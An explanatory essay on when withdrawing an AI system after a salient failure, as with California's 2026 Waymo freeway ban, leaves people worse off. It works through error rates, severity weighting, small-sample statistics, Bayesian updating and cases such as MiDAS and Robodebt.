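# When a visible AI error sends an institution back to a worse human process

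## The claim and its premises

Hospitals, transport agencies, police departments and child-protection offices use AI systems for work that people once did alone. Both the systems and the people make mistakes. Sometimes a system's mistake becomes public, and the institution withdraws the system and gives the work back to its staff. If the system was causing less harm than the staff do, this decision harms people who would otherwise have been spared. That harm is hard to see, because a missed diagnosis or a crash with a person at the wheel is an ordinary event that few would connect with a policy made months earlier.

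A decision in California outwardly resembles such a case. On November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, from running its driverless cars on freeways, calling the service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. The company said that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. But over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, Waymo counts 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

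The objection to decisions of this kind is an argument in five steps:

1. The AI system is net safer than the human process that would replace it.
2. A salient failure leads the institution to withdraw the system.
3. The failure gave little new information about how often the system errs.
4. The worse process then runs for long enough to matter.
5. So avoidable harm follows.

"Net safer" means causing less total harm than the process that would actually take over, across the same cases and with severe harms weighing more than minor ones. "Long enough" depends on exposure, the amount of activity in which an error could occur, such as miles driven or scans read. Together they fix the size of the loss:

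extra harm = (human rate of harm − system's rate of harm) × exposure during the withdrawal

If the system has the higher rate, the result is negative and the withdrawal prevents harm. On city streets, Waymo reports 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 0.21 for human drivers. The difference is 0.20, or about one additional serious crash for every five million miles that go back to average human drivers. Waymo's cars cover millions of miles a week, so a complete shutdown of the city service would return five million miles to human drivers within a few weeks, though nobody could identify the additional crash afterwards.

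### Definitions

Reversion occurs when an institution withdraws an automated system and returns to the human process that the system replaced or assisted. For example, a hospital reverts if it switches off an automated alarm for deteriorating patients after the press reports a death the alarm missed, and relies on nurses' rounds again.

A salient failure is an error that people notice, easily understand and report widely, whatever it reveals about the error rate. The Highway Patrol incident is an example. A driver filmed the Waymo, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the footage became popular on social media.

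Two further terms describe opposite tendencies in individuals. Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human judge over an algorithm that performs as well or better. For example, a patient might insist that a doctor read a scan despite knowing that the software misses fewer tumours. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation when other evidence shows that it is wrong, as when a driver obeys the satellite navigation and turns into a road with a "closed" sign across it.

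Some writers use "algorithm aversion" less strictly. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) separates three situations in which people favour the human: the algorithm is known to do better, nobody knows which does better, or the human does better. The preference looks like a mistake when the algorithm does better, though Sunstein and Gaffe allow that a particular case may offer a good reason to trust the person. When nobody knows which does better, the preference may or may not be a mistake. Many institutions are probably in that position, because they have never measured their human baseline, the rate at which people err on the same task under the same conditions. Without that baseline, neither an agency nor its critics can show whether its AI system was safer overall.

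Aversion also differs from reversion in that it is a person's preference, while reversion is something an institution does. An institution may revert for reasons unrelated to anyone's trust in algorithms, such as an insurer's demand. Conversely, a department full of sceptics may keep a system for years because it has signed a contract.

Three other events resemble reversion, one of which is a short pause. Sataua reports that Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide after similar incidents in May 2026 and began to bring them back in late July. Such a pause can still do harm, and its length alone does not determine when it becomes a reversion, because a fleet that drives millions of miles a week builds up exposure far faster than a program that reads ten scans a day.

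An institution may also keep the system but narrow its operating domain, the conditions in which it is allowed to work. The November order did this. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on surface streets, where the company provides more than half a million rides a week, so California has restricted the service rather than reverted. But people are again doing all the driving on freeway trips (Waymo is still testing on freeways in some markets, with specialists behind the wheel), and if the restriction became permanent, it could fairly be called a reversion on freeways.

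Institutions also withdraw AI tools because of cost or lack of use. A clinic may let a licence lapse because the price went up or because the staff had stopped opening the program. Its patients may be worse off, but a remedy aimed at overreaction to errors would not help them, because no public error caused the change.

### Where the ideas come from

The oldest part of the argument is the finding that a simple formula can match or beat an expert. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the facts about a person in his or her head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines the same facts. He had between 16 and 20 usable comparisons, depending on how strictly one admits them. Meehl wrote, in a passage quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical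 Prediction*, that the formula did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one of them. Grove and Meehl (1996) explain in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the exception's statistics were inflated and that Meehl should have scored it as a tie.

In one of the studies, published by the Illinois parole board in 1928, the sociologist Burgess examined 3,000 prisoners released on parole. For each one he took 21 facts, including the nature of the crime and the sentence, and counted how many favoured success. Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. In Meehl's account, when the psychiatrists predicted success they were right slightly more often than the count, 85% and 80% of the time against 76%. When they predicted failure they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the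 count. The percentages do not refer to the same people, because the psychiatrists left an unknown number of doubtful cases undecided while the count gave an answer for everybody. Any comparison of an AI system with its human predecessors has the same problem if one side can leave the hard cases undecided.

Grove and Meehl report a much larger tally that guarded against this by excluding studies in which the formula and the clinicians had made predictions for different sets of people. It covered 136 studies, in fields from medical diagnosis to business bankruptcy. A method counted as better only if it won by a margin large enough to matter in practice, equivalent to a hit rate of 60% against 50%. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the clinician. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, which makes the result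 harder to dismiss.

The studies measure accuracy, but judging safety also requires weighing the harm done by each kind of mistake. Paroling a prisoner who reoffends and keeping a harmless one in prison are both errors, but they hurt different people. Meehl was more guarded in 1954 than his book's later reputation suggests, and noted that nearly all the studies predicted only success in training, relapse into crime or recovery from major psychosis. Grove and Meehl complain that most professionals kept using their own judgment despite decades of results against it, but most of those professionals had never handed the work to a formula, and no public failure had prompted them to refuse one. Meehl's literature therefore supports the idea that institutions can prefer a worse human process, but offers little evidence about what makes an institution give up a better automated one.

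Engineering psychology supplied terms for the second problem. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the ways people go wrong with automation such as alarms and autopilots. They define use as the operator's voluntary decision to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. Automation bias is one form of misuse. Disuse is the opposite fault, which Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) describe as under-use in *A Framework of Automation Use*.

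Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. An institution's return to a human process resembles the paper mill case, except that operators can't turn a controller back on once their employer has removed it.

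Misuse also complicates the claim. A system that is accurate on its own may do worse when the people using it stop checking its output, or when they wrongly override it. In one of Meehl's studies, on the grades of college freshmen, counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula itself, although the difference was of borderline significance. Where an institution uses AI as an aid, then, the relevant comparison is between unaided staff and staff using the system, rather than between unaided staff and the system's score in a laboratory test.

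The name "algorithm aversion" comes from the most recent of the three sources, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reported that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

### Where the argument can break

Any of the five steps can fail while the others hold. Anyone who cites a case of harmful reversion, whether on a railway, in a child-protection office or in a hospital, therefore needs evidence for every step. The case of California's freeway order looks doubtful at one of the early steps.

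The argument's first step, net safety, is unproven on freeways. Waymo's 95% figure compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets. The company leaves freeways out of the human benchmark and says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The figure may well carry over, but it was not measured on the roads from which the department removed the cars. The benchmark also covers all drivers in the area, rather than just those who would pick up Waymo's passengers, and the company says no public data exist for taxis and ride-hailing alone. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT whom Sataua interviewed, adds that the software keeps changing, so old miles are an uncertain guide to how the present car performs. None of this shows that the cars are dangerous on freeways.

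The premise that the visible error caused the institution's response can also be false. The video attracted attention, and the department says the incident with the Highway Patrol contributed to the order, but the main reason was a repeated fault. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), a spokesperson cites "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working, and notes that these continued despite corrective measures taken after similar incidents on May 18.

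The cars in the November incidents hit nobody, so the incidents added nothing to the count of injury crashes, but they were quite informative about whether the repair had worked. An injury rate across hundreds of millions of miles can stay excellent while one specific, correctable fault puts road crews at risk, and an institution may reasonably respond to that fault without changing its mind about the rate.

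It is unclear how long the California restriction will last, because it stays in place until Waymo satisfies the department that it has taken effective corrective action. If that takes a few weeks, the loss is small even on the assumptions most favourable to the company, but it could be much larger if it takes years.

Even if a system was safer, one uninformative failure brought it down, and the human process then ran for years, the harm was avoidable only if the agency could realistically have kept the system. Keeping it running might have caused public anger that forced a wider ban. Withdrawing it might also have pushed the developer into a repair that prevents more injuries later than the interruption caused. Waymo points to a RAND Corporation study that modelled the choice between deploying automated cars only slightly safer than people and waiting years for much better ones, and found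 that deploying earlier prevented more harm. That is a serious argument against waiting for perfection, but it concerns when to start a system. A regulator who takes a system off the road to get a fault repaired, and then readmits it, faces a different choice.

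## What it means for an AI system to be net safer

A list of a system's errors cannot show whether it was net safer, because that depends on rates. A robotaxi fleet that doubles its mileage will usually have more crashes than the year before, even if each car drives a little better. Incident reports help identify hazards, but as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues, studies that also count exposure, such as miles driven, are better evidence for a comparison, provided that the two sides match in geography, road type and operating conditions.

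Severity enters the comparison through the harm rate, which for either process is

harm rate = sum, over every kind of error, of (errors of that kind per case × severity weight)

The earlier formula for extra harm then needs one more term, for the transition:

cost of reversion = cases per year × (human harm rate − AI harm rate) × years + transition costs

Transition costs are the harm that the change itself causes, such as delays while an employer hires and trains people. They are measured in the same units as the other quantities in the comparison.

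An imaginary screening programme reads one million scans a year. For now, missed tumours are the only harm counted. People miss 20 tumours in every 10,000 scans and the AI misses 12. That is 2,000 misses a year against 1,200, so going back to human readers for a year would lead to 800 extra misses, leaving aside any effects of the transition itself. Going back for three months would lead to 200.

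### What an average can hide

The AI's 12 per 10,000 may be the average of two very different rates. Suppose that it misses 8 per 10,000 in the common 95% of scans and 88 in the other 5%, which might come from an old make of scanner that barely appeared in its training data. The average is still 12 (0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 88). If people miss 20 in both groups, the programme has these options:

| Who reads the scans | Misses in 950,000 common scans | Misses in 50,000 rare scans | Total per year |
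|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| AI reads everything | 760 | 440 | 1,200 |
| AI reads the common scans, people the rare ones | 760 | 100 | 860 |

After a bad error on an old scanner, switching the AI off entirely would lead to 1,140 more misses a year than splitting the work, and leaving it on everything because of its average performance would lead to 340 more.

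The split works only if someone can identify the rare scans before anyone reads them. It also relies on people reading those scans as accurately as the rest, which may be false, because a scan that is hard for a machine is sometimes hard for a person too. If people missed 100 per 10,000 on the old scanner, giving them those scans would add 60 misses a year. The programme needs to measure human performance on the rare scans separately, and since only one scan in twenty is rare, collecting a sample of a given size takes twenty times as long.

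The average also doesn't show who gets hurt. If the AI reads every scan, it misses 440 cases among patients from the old scanner, where human readers would have missed 100, although the programme as a whole has 800 fewer misses. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call this risk transfer. They doubt that the public will accept it, especially if the group is already vulnerable, as road workers and children are. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated cars halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They argue that a net reduction in harm is necessary but not sufficient. That may well be the right standard for what a society should tolerate, but an institution that reverts to the human process for this reason still incurs the cost in the formula.

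Waymo's record is uneven in a milder way. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in collisions between vehicles at intersections and 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions. The cars do better in both, so neither resembles the 88. But as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out, a crash type whose rate falls by more than the total shrinks as a share of crashes. A type whose rate falls by less grows as a share, so front-to-rear collisions will make up a larger share of a robotaxi fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes. A reader who sees only the shares could conclude that the cars are bad at avoiding them.

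### Misses, false alarms and deaths

A detection system can usually reduce its misses by flagging more cases. Suppose that human readers raise 300 false alarms per 10,000 scans and the AI raises 500, each leading to a needless biopsy. The AI then has 8 fewer misses and 200 more false alarms, so the two processes are equally safe if a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the AI is safer, with a harm rate of 22 against 26 for the human readers, measured in units of one miss. If it is 20 times as bad, the human readers are slightly safer, at 35 against 37. That ratio cannot be measured, and patients may disagree with the programme's managers about it. A claim of net safety is much more useful if it includes the ratio at which the conclusion would reverse.

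The worst harms are often the rarest, which makes them hard to weigh. Waymo sensibly puts deaths and serious injuries into one category, because if it counted serious injuries alone, a technology that turned them into deaths would appear to be an improvement. But the combined figure provides little information about deaths, which a severity-weighted total would need to count separately.

### Who would take over

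Comparing the AI with the best available experts is reasonable for a clinic with few patients but misleading for a national programme, where those experts can't read every scan. Suppose a panel of specialists misses only 9 tumours per 10,000 scans, which makes the AI look like a poor choice, but can read only 50,000 scans a year. If the programme went back to human readers, ordinary readers would take the other 950,000 scans, and the overall human rate would be about 19.5 missed tumours per 10,000. The specialists would do most good reading the old scanner's 50,000 scans. If they still missed only 9 per 10,000 there, the total number of missed tumours would fall from 860 to 805.

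The same issue arises with robotaxis. Waymo's main benchmark uses the average driver, but its research on avoiding collisions uses a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. That model is a demanding engineering target, but no city could replace its robotaxis with drivers like that.

Where people drive also matters. Koopman and Widen note that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania are about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. An automated fleet that kept to the turnpike would look far safer than the state's average driver even if it drove no better.

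The safety comparison also depends on equipment. An automated car may have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Koopman and Widen describe a case in which the braking accounts for the whole safety gain and the computer driver makes the car somewhat less safe, which they call a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall (2023) in which early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off, after adjustment, although their cars still did much better than the average American vehicle. An owner who stops using the automation drives the same car by hand, so the national average is the wrong comparison. A robotaxi passenger who goes back to human drivers would ride in a different car, possibly an old one.

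Newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers, at least in insurance claims. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population over 25.3 million miles. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to people driving the newest generation of cars.

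Even the unit of counting can distort a comparison. Waymo gives the example of two human-driven cars that each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, which is one crash but two crashed cars in 200 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and hits a car from outside its fleet has one crashed car in 100 miles, the same rate as the human drivers. Dividing crashes by miles for the people but crashed cars by miles for the fleet would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous.

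Readers who take over after three years of approving an AI's results may also have lost skill. If they now miss 26 cases per 10,000 rather than 20, a year's reversion causes 1,400 additional misses instead of 800. Using the AI is partly the cause of this, and a programme deciding whether to buy a system should count the likely loss of skill against it. But a programme deciding whether to withdraw one has to use the miss rate its staff would have now. A system can therefore be net safer than its present replacement even if it was never safer than the staff who worked there before it arrived.

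### People working with AI

Many institutions use AI as an aid, and some respond to an error by putting a person in charge of the system's output. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever of the two did better alone.

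A reader working with an AI can do better than the reader alone but worse than the AI alone. In the screening programme, a reader who checks the AI's work might catch 3 of its 12 misses per 10,000 and wrongly overrule 5 of its correct findings. Together they would miss 14, compared with 20 for the reader alone and 12 for the AI alone. A hospital that takes a good assistive tool away from its staff should therefore expect worse results on average, but adding a human check to a stronger system may also reduce accuracy.

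The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern and suggested when combining people with AI helps. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in this meta-analysis the combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists ways a human checker can worsen a stronger system's results, including intervening needlessly and becoming less vigilant after a long run of accurate outputs.

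The experiments may put the human partner at a disadvantage, though. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 result. Participants typically did about 30 trials in a single session, with no practice and without learning which answers had been right. Only 10 of the studies gave feedback on outcomes in any condition. With feedback, the human-AI combination performed roughly as well as the better of the two alone (an effect of 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback). Where participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the combination did clearly worse (−0.31). The evidence for a benefit from feedback is tentative, since none of the studies varied feedback within an experiment. Still, a radiologist who later sees the biopsy results has a chance to learn when the tool is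 unreliable, which most of these participants did not have.

Neither meta-analysis measured harm. The pooled outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and results differ so much between experiments that the average is a weak guide to any particular hospital. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates do not show whether people keep their skills. They found better results where people and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different sub-tasks. This is only an association, but it is consistent with the calculation for sending the old scanner's images to people and the rest to the AI.

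### What a clean record proves

A programme can also overestimate how much it knows about a rate. Suppose that a trial of the AI on n scans finds no misses at all. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact version. The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is good enough when n is above about 30.

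After 1,000 scans without a miss, the upper bound is 30 misses per 10,000, which is worse than the human readers' 20. A reader who misses 20 per 10,000 would get through 1,000 scans without a miss about one time in seven. After 10,000 scans without a miss, the bound falls to 3 per 10,000. Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they also apply it to subgroups. Only about 500 of the 10,000 scans would come from the old scanner, and for those the bound is 60 per 10,000. Even a trial of 10,000 scans without a miss would not show whether the AI matches people on the rare scans.

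All this assumes that someone would have noticed a miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked and how long they followed the patients.

Software updates make it unclear which cases to count in n. Miles driven by older versions are an uncertain guide to a new one, as Reimer warned, but discarding them would leave every new version without evidence. Waymo pools its driverless miles across releases because smaller slices would have too little statistical power, and notes that recent miles make up most of the total. This would be a minor problem in the screening programme, which reads about 19,000 scans a week. People would miss about 38 tumours in those scans, and the AI about 23. If the misses came to light promptly, the programme could tell within a week or two that a new version's performance had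 fallen to the human level. For a harm a thousand times rarer, the same check would take 19 years or more.

One update can also reach every car in a fleet at once. Koopman and Widen warn that a defective release could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company rolled it back. If the risk comes with each update, the sample size should be the number of updates. After 30 updates without a disaster, the upper bound on the chance that the next one causes a disaster is still about 10%, regardless of how many miles the cars have driven.

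### The RAND calculations

The best-known use of this reasoning is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

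A self-driving fleet that did have deaths would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was 20% less deadly than human drivers. Injuries are much more common, so a test based on them would take 3.9 million miles if there were no injuries, or 161 million to show a 20% improvement. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode at the time of the study. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before a launch. They also warned that the death rate for human drivers changes over time, having fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design.

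Waymo has since driven enough to settle the question for injuries, at least on city streets. Its 271.3 million driverless miles are well past the 161 million needed to show a 20% advantage, and its advantage is much larger than that, which reduces the miles required. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a car twice as safe as people needs roughly a tenth of the miles that a car 20% safer needs. Waymo's reductions in injury crashes are statistically significant. Its mileage is still too low to settle the question for deaths. The total is just short of what would be required at the 2013 national rate even with no deaths, and Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a difference in fatalities.

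The other RAND study is the one that Waymo cites in favour of early deployment. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves took early to mean 10% safer than the average driver and late to mean 75% or 90% safer. Under none of the conditions they examined did waiting lead to fewer deaths in the long term. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article about the study, describes two of its 500 scenarios. Cars that went on sale in 2020, slightly safer than people, would have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. Nearly perfect cars that went on sale in 2040 would have saved 580,000. (The article discloses that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a company developing autonomous vehicles, and states that this had no influence on the work.)

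These totals come from a model, and events have not followed the scenario, since Waymo's miles come from a taxi service in a few cities rather than from cars sold to the public. Much of the gap between the totals comes from the twenty-year head start and the assumption that cars improve faster the more they drive. If that assumption is right, reversion has another drawback that the formula omits, because a system that is out of service stops gaining experience.

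Kalra thought the right safety threshold for selling self-driving cars probably lay somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash against one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all.

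## How much one failure should count

How much a single failure reveals about a system's error rate depends largely on how much evidence people had before the failure. People who argue against reversion assume that one failure reveals little, but that is true of only some systems.

### Updating an error rate

A standard statistical method, the gamma-Poisson model, shows the effect of one event with simple arithmetic. It treats events as occurring at random, at a steady but unknown rate. The starting belief about that rate, called the prior, consists of a number of events and the exposure they came from. (These two numbers define a curve, the gamma distribution, which shows how plausible each possible rate is.) Suppose a robotaxi fleet has had 4 serious crashes in 100 million miles and then has one more in the next 10 million. The update takes three steps:

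1. Add the new crash to the old ones: 4 + 1 = 5.
2. Add the new miles to the old ones: 100 million + 10 million = 110 million.
3. Divide: 5 crashes in 110 million miles is about 4.5 per 100 million.

The estimate has risen from 4 to 4.5 crashes per 100 million miles. Nygren (2026) explains in *Gamma–Poisson Conjugacy for One Count Rate* that the result is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new data. The latest 10 million miles alone give a rate of 10, which looks alarming, but they make up only one-eleventh of the evidence. Even if the true rate were 4, the fleet would have at least one crash in about a third of 10-million-mile stretches.

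A second fleet has the same starting estimate of 4 crashes per 100 million miles, but the evidence for it is equivalent to only 10 million miles of driving. Perhaps the cars have hardly driven, and the estimate comes from simulations to which the engineers give only that much weight. At the estimated rate, 10 million miles would produce 0.4 crashes on average. Adding the new crash and the 10 million new miles gives 1.4 crashes in 20 million miles, or 7 per 100 million. The new data make up half of the evidence, so the updated estimate is halfway between the starting estimate of 4 and the rate of 10 in the new data.

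If human drivers had 6 such crashes per 100 million miles, the first fleet would still look safer than them, but the second would not. In the same model, the chance that the first fleet is really worse than human drivers rises from 15% to 21%, and the chance for the second rises from 21% to 46%. A regulator who took the second fleet off the road after one crash would not be overreacting.

Nygren also works through a medical example, from a textbook by Jim Albert, about deaths within 30 days of a heart transplant. One hospital had a single death against an exposure of 66, a raw rate 14 times the national one. The prior, based on historical national data, was equivalent to an exposure of more than 15,000, so the hospital's estimated death rate rose by only about 6%. That is reasonable if the hospital resembles the others, but a hospital with an incompetent surgeon would get the same low estimate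 until more patients died.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when there are few failures, the method's conclusions depend heavily on the choice of prior. It proposes starting from a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that an automated car is 100 times less deadly than human drivers, and adopting the most pessimistic prior consistent with it. A fleet would then need to drive 69 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. If the initial confidence were only 10%, it would need to drive 476 million.

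The same work describes a hypothetical company that blames a death on bad luck and asks to keep driving until it has restored its earlier claim about safety. If the engineers had the very ambitious aim of a car 100 times safer than human drivers, the extra distance needed to restore that claim approaches about 9 billion miles for a fleet with an extremely long clean record. Even without that extra driving, the fleet could still have ample evidence that it is safer than human drivers, which is enough to argue against going back to them.

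### When one failure justifies stopping

The arithmetic assumes that failures are independent accidents and that the operator counts all of them. Several good reasons for stopping after one failure cast doubt on those assumptions. Others concern fairness, which a failure rate does not measure.

A failure may reveal a defect that every copy of the system shares. From 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest a data-import fault often led the program to accuse people without the information it needed. An official who loses a file wrongs one claimant, but a fault like this can wrong thousands. The best reply is that the measured error rate already includes the effects of a long-standing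 defect, so finding it makes the system no worse than its record, and a single repair can reach every copy. That reply fails if nobody has measured the rate, or if a recent update introduced the defect.

A failure can also show that an earlier repair did not work, as when Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones. Suppose engineers are 90% sure of a repair, and the chance of seeing the fault again within a month is 1% if the repair works and 50% if it doesn't. One recurrence in that month cuts the probability that the repair works from 90% to about 15%. It is also a reason to trust the developer's next assurance less. But a partial repair may still have made the fault rarer, and a persistent fault in a system that is much safer overall doesn't make the human process any safer. Whether the fault warrants a full stop depends on how much harm it can do while the engineers try again.

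The failure may have occurred in a condition where the AI performs worse than its average, like the old scanner that supplied 5% of the images in the imaginary screening programme. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes a more troubling example. Algorithms that predict sepsis or sort patients by risk may underestimate the danger to non-white patients if their training data were skewed, so those patients get fewer alerts and later treatment. One missed case in such a group deserves more weight, because the system has handled fewer cases from it. But almost any failure looks exceptional if someone defines the category narrowly enough afterwards, for example "old scanner, night shift, left lung", so an investigator needs a reason to think the category matters, such as a gap in the training data. Even then, people can usually take over only those cases, as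 with the old scanner, and leave the rest to the AI.

A crash count is unreliable if the operator hides crashes. If the first fleet had reported 4 crashes and hidden another 4, its true record would be 8 per 100 million miles, worse than the human drivers' 6. The California Assembly Transportation Committee notes that the robotaxi company Cruise, which failed to disclose part of a crash to regulators, lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing. A defender of the system can answer that a company's dishonesty is not evidence about how its cars drive, that police reports and insurance claims offer an independent check, and that human drivers also hide mistakes. This is persuasive where such checks exist. Where the operator holds the only records, a regulator has no reliable crash rate to use, and suspending the system is defensible until somebody else has seen the logs.

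A system may also harm people whom the old process had kept safe, which Koopman and Widen describe as risk transfer. A road worker hit by a robotaxi gains nothing from the crashes that its passengers avoided. But going back to the old process also transfers risk, back to the people the system was protecting, who did not agree to it either. The two groups' claims are therefore more equal than they first appear, though there is still a case for protecting road workers by other means, such as keeping the cars away from road works.

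Finally, there may be nobody to hold accountable or to hear an appeal. State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) describes a lawsuit over MiDAS, the state's automated unemployment claims system, alleging that the unemployment agency had seized pay and tax refunds without due process. The state's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Only 8% of the appeals that were heard upheld the finding of fraud.

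Missing appeals are a safety problem as well as an injustice, because agencies learn from appeals that they were wrong. This is why the numbers for MiDAS remain unsettled. A state review put its error rate at 93%, but InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* notes that this figure applies to findings that no person had reviewed. At that point the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings were false. The Ford School (2024) later put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

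An institution can often restore accountability without withdrawing the system. California has done this for traffic offences by letting police cite the company when a driverless car commits a moving violation (Rodriguez 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). But a ticket after the event is a poor substitute for a hearing before the state takes someone's wages. A fraud finding is a judgment about a person, and if nobody can contest it, better accuracy does not fix the problem.

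### Keeping a harmful system too long

Institutions also make the opposite mistake of continuing what doesn't work. Public-health researchers call both errors "mis-implementation". According to *So what?*, an article on implementation science, US state health departments end almost 40% of their evidence-based programmes when they should continue them. If a rule made withdrawal harder after any failure, institutions would end fewer things that work but continue more that don't.

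Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm the second can do. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used an automated process to find people it believed had been overpaid welfare. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that the department took each person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

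Averaging can make an honest recipient appear to have hidden income. For example, a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then loses her job, claims benefits for the second half, and truthfully declares no income in those 13 fortnights. Averaging assigns her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars. To clear herself, she would have to find old payslips. Joel Townsend of Monash Law Clinics told the journal that the scheme in effect shifted the burden of proof from the agency to the recipients.

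One such case should have counted for a great deal, because the method itself puts anyone with uneven earnings at risk, and no statistical trial is needed to see this. The *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that income averaging, as used, was neither accurate nor lawful.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records heavy public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016, but the department continued it until November 2019. Before it ended, several oversight agencies held inquiries and a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government that took office afterwards says there were more than 500,000 victims, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Robodebt was a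 crude calculation rather than a modern AI system, but it shows that visible failures do not reliably lead institutions to withdraw a system, even when they should.

### Responses short of withdrawal

Much of the disagreement about stopping a system disappears once there are options besides on and off. As a rough comparison, the AI in the imaginary screening programme misses 1,200 tumours a year when it reads every scan, and human readers would miss 2,000.

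| Response | Misses, compared with leaving the AI on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for two weeks | About 30 more | Can become permanent if nobody has to decide by a set date |
| Narrower operating domain: people read the old scanner's images | 340 fewer a year | Staff must recognise those images beforehand and read them well |
| Software recall: the developer replaces the faulty version everywhere | Depends on the new version | A bad replacement also reaches every copy |
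| Added review: a person checks every result | 200 more a year | Reviewers approve errors and overrule correct findings |
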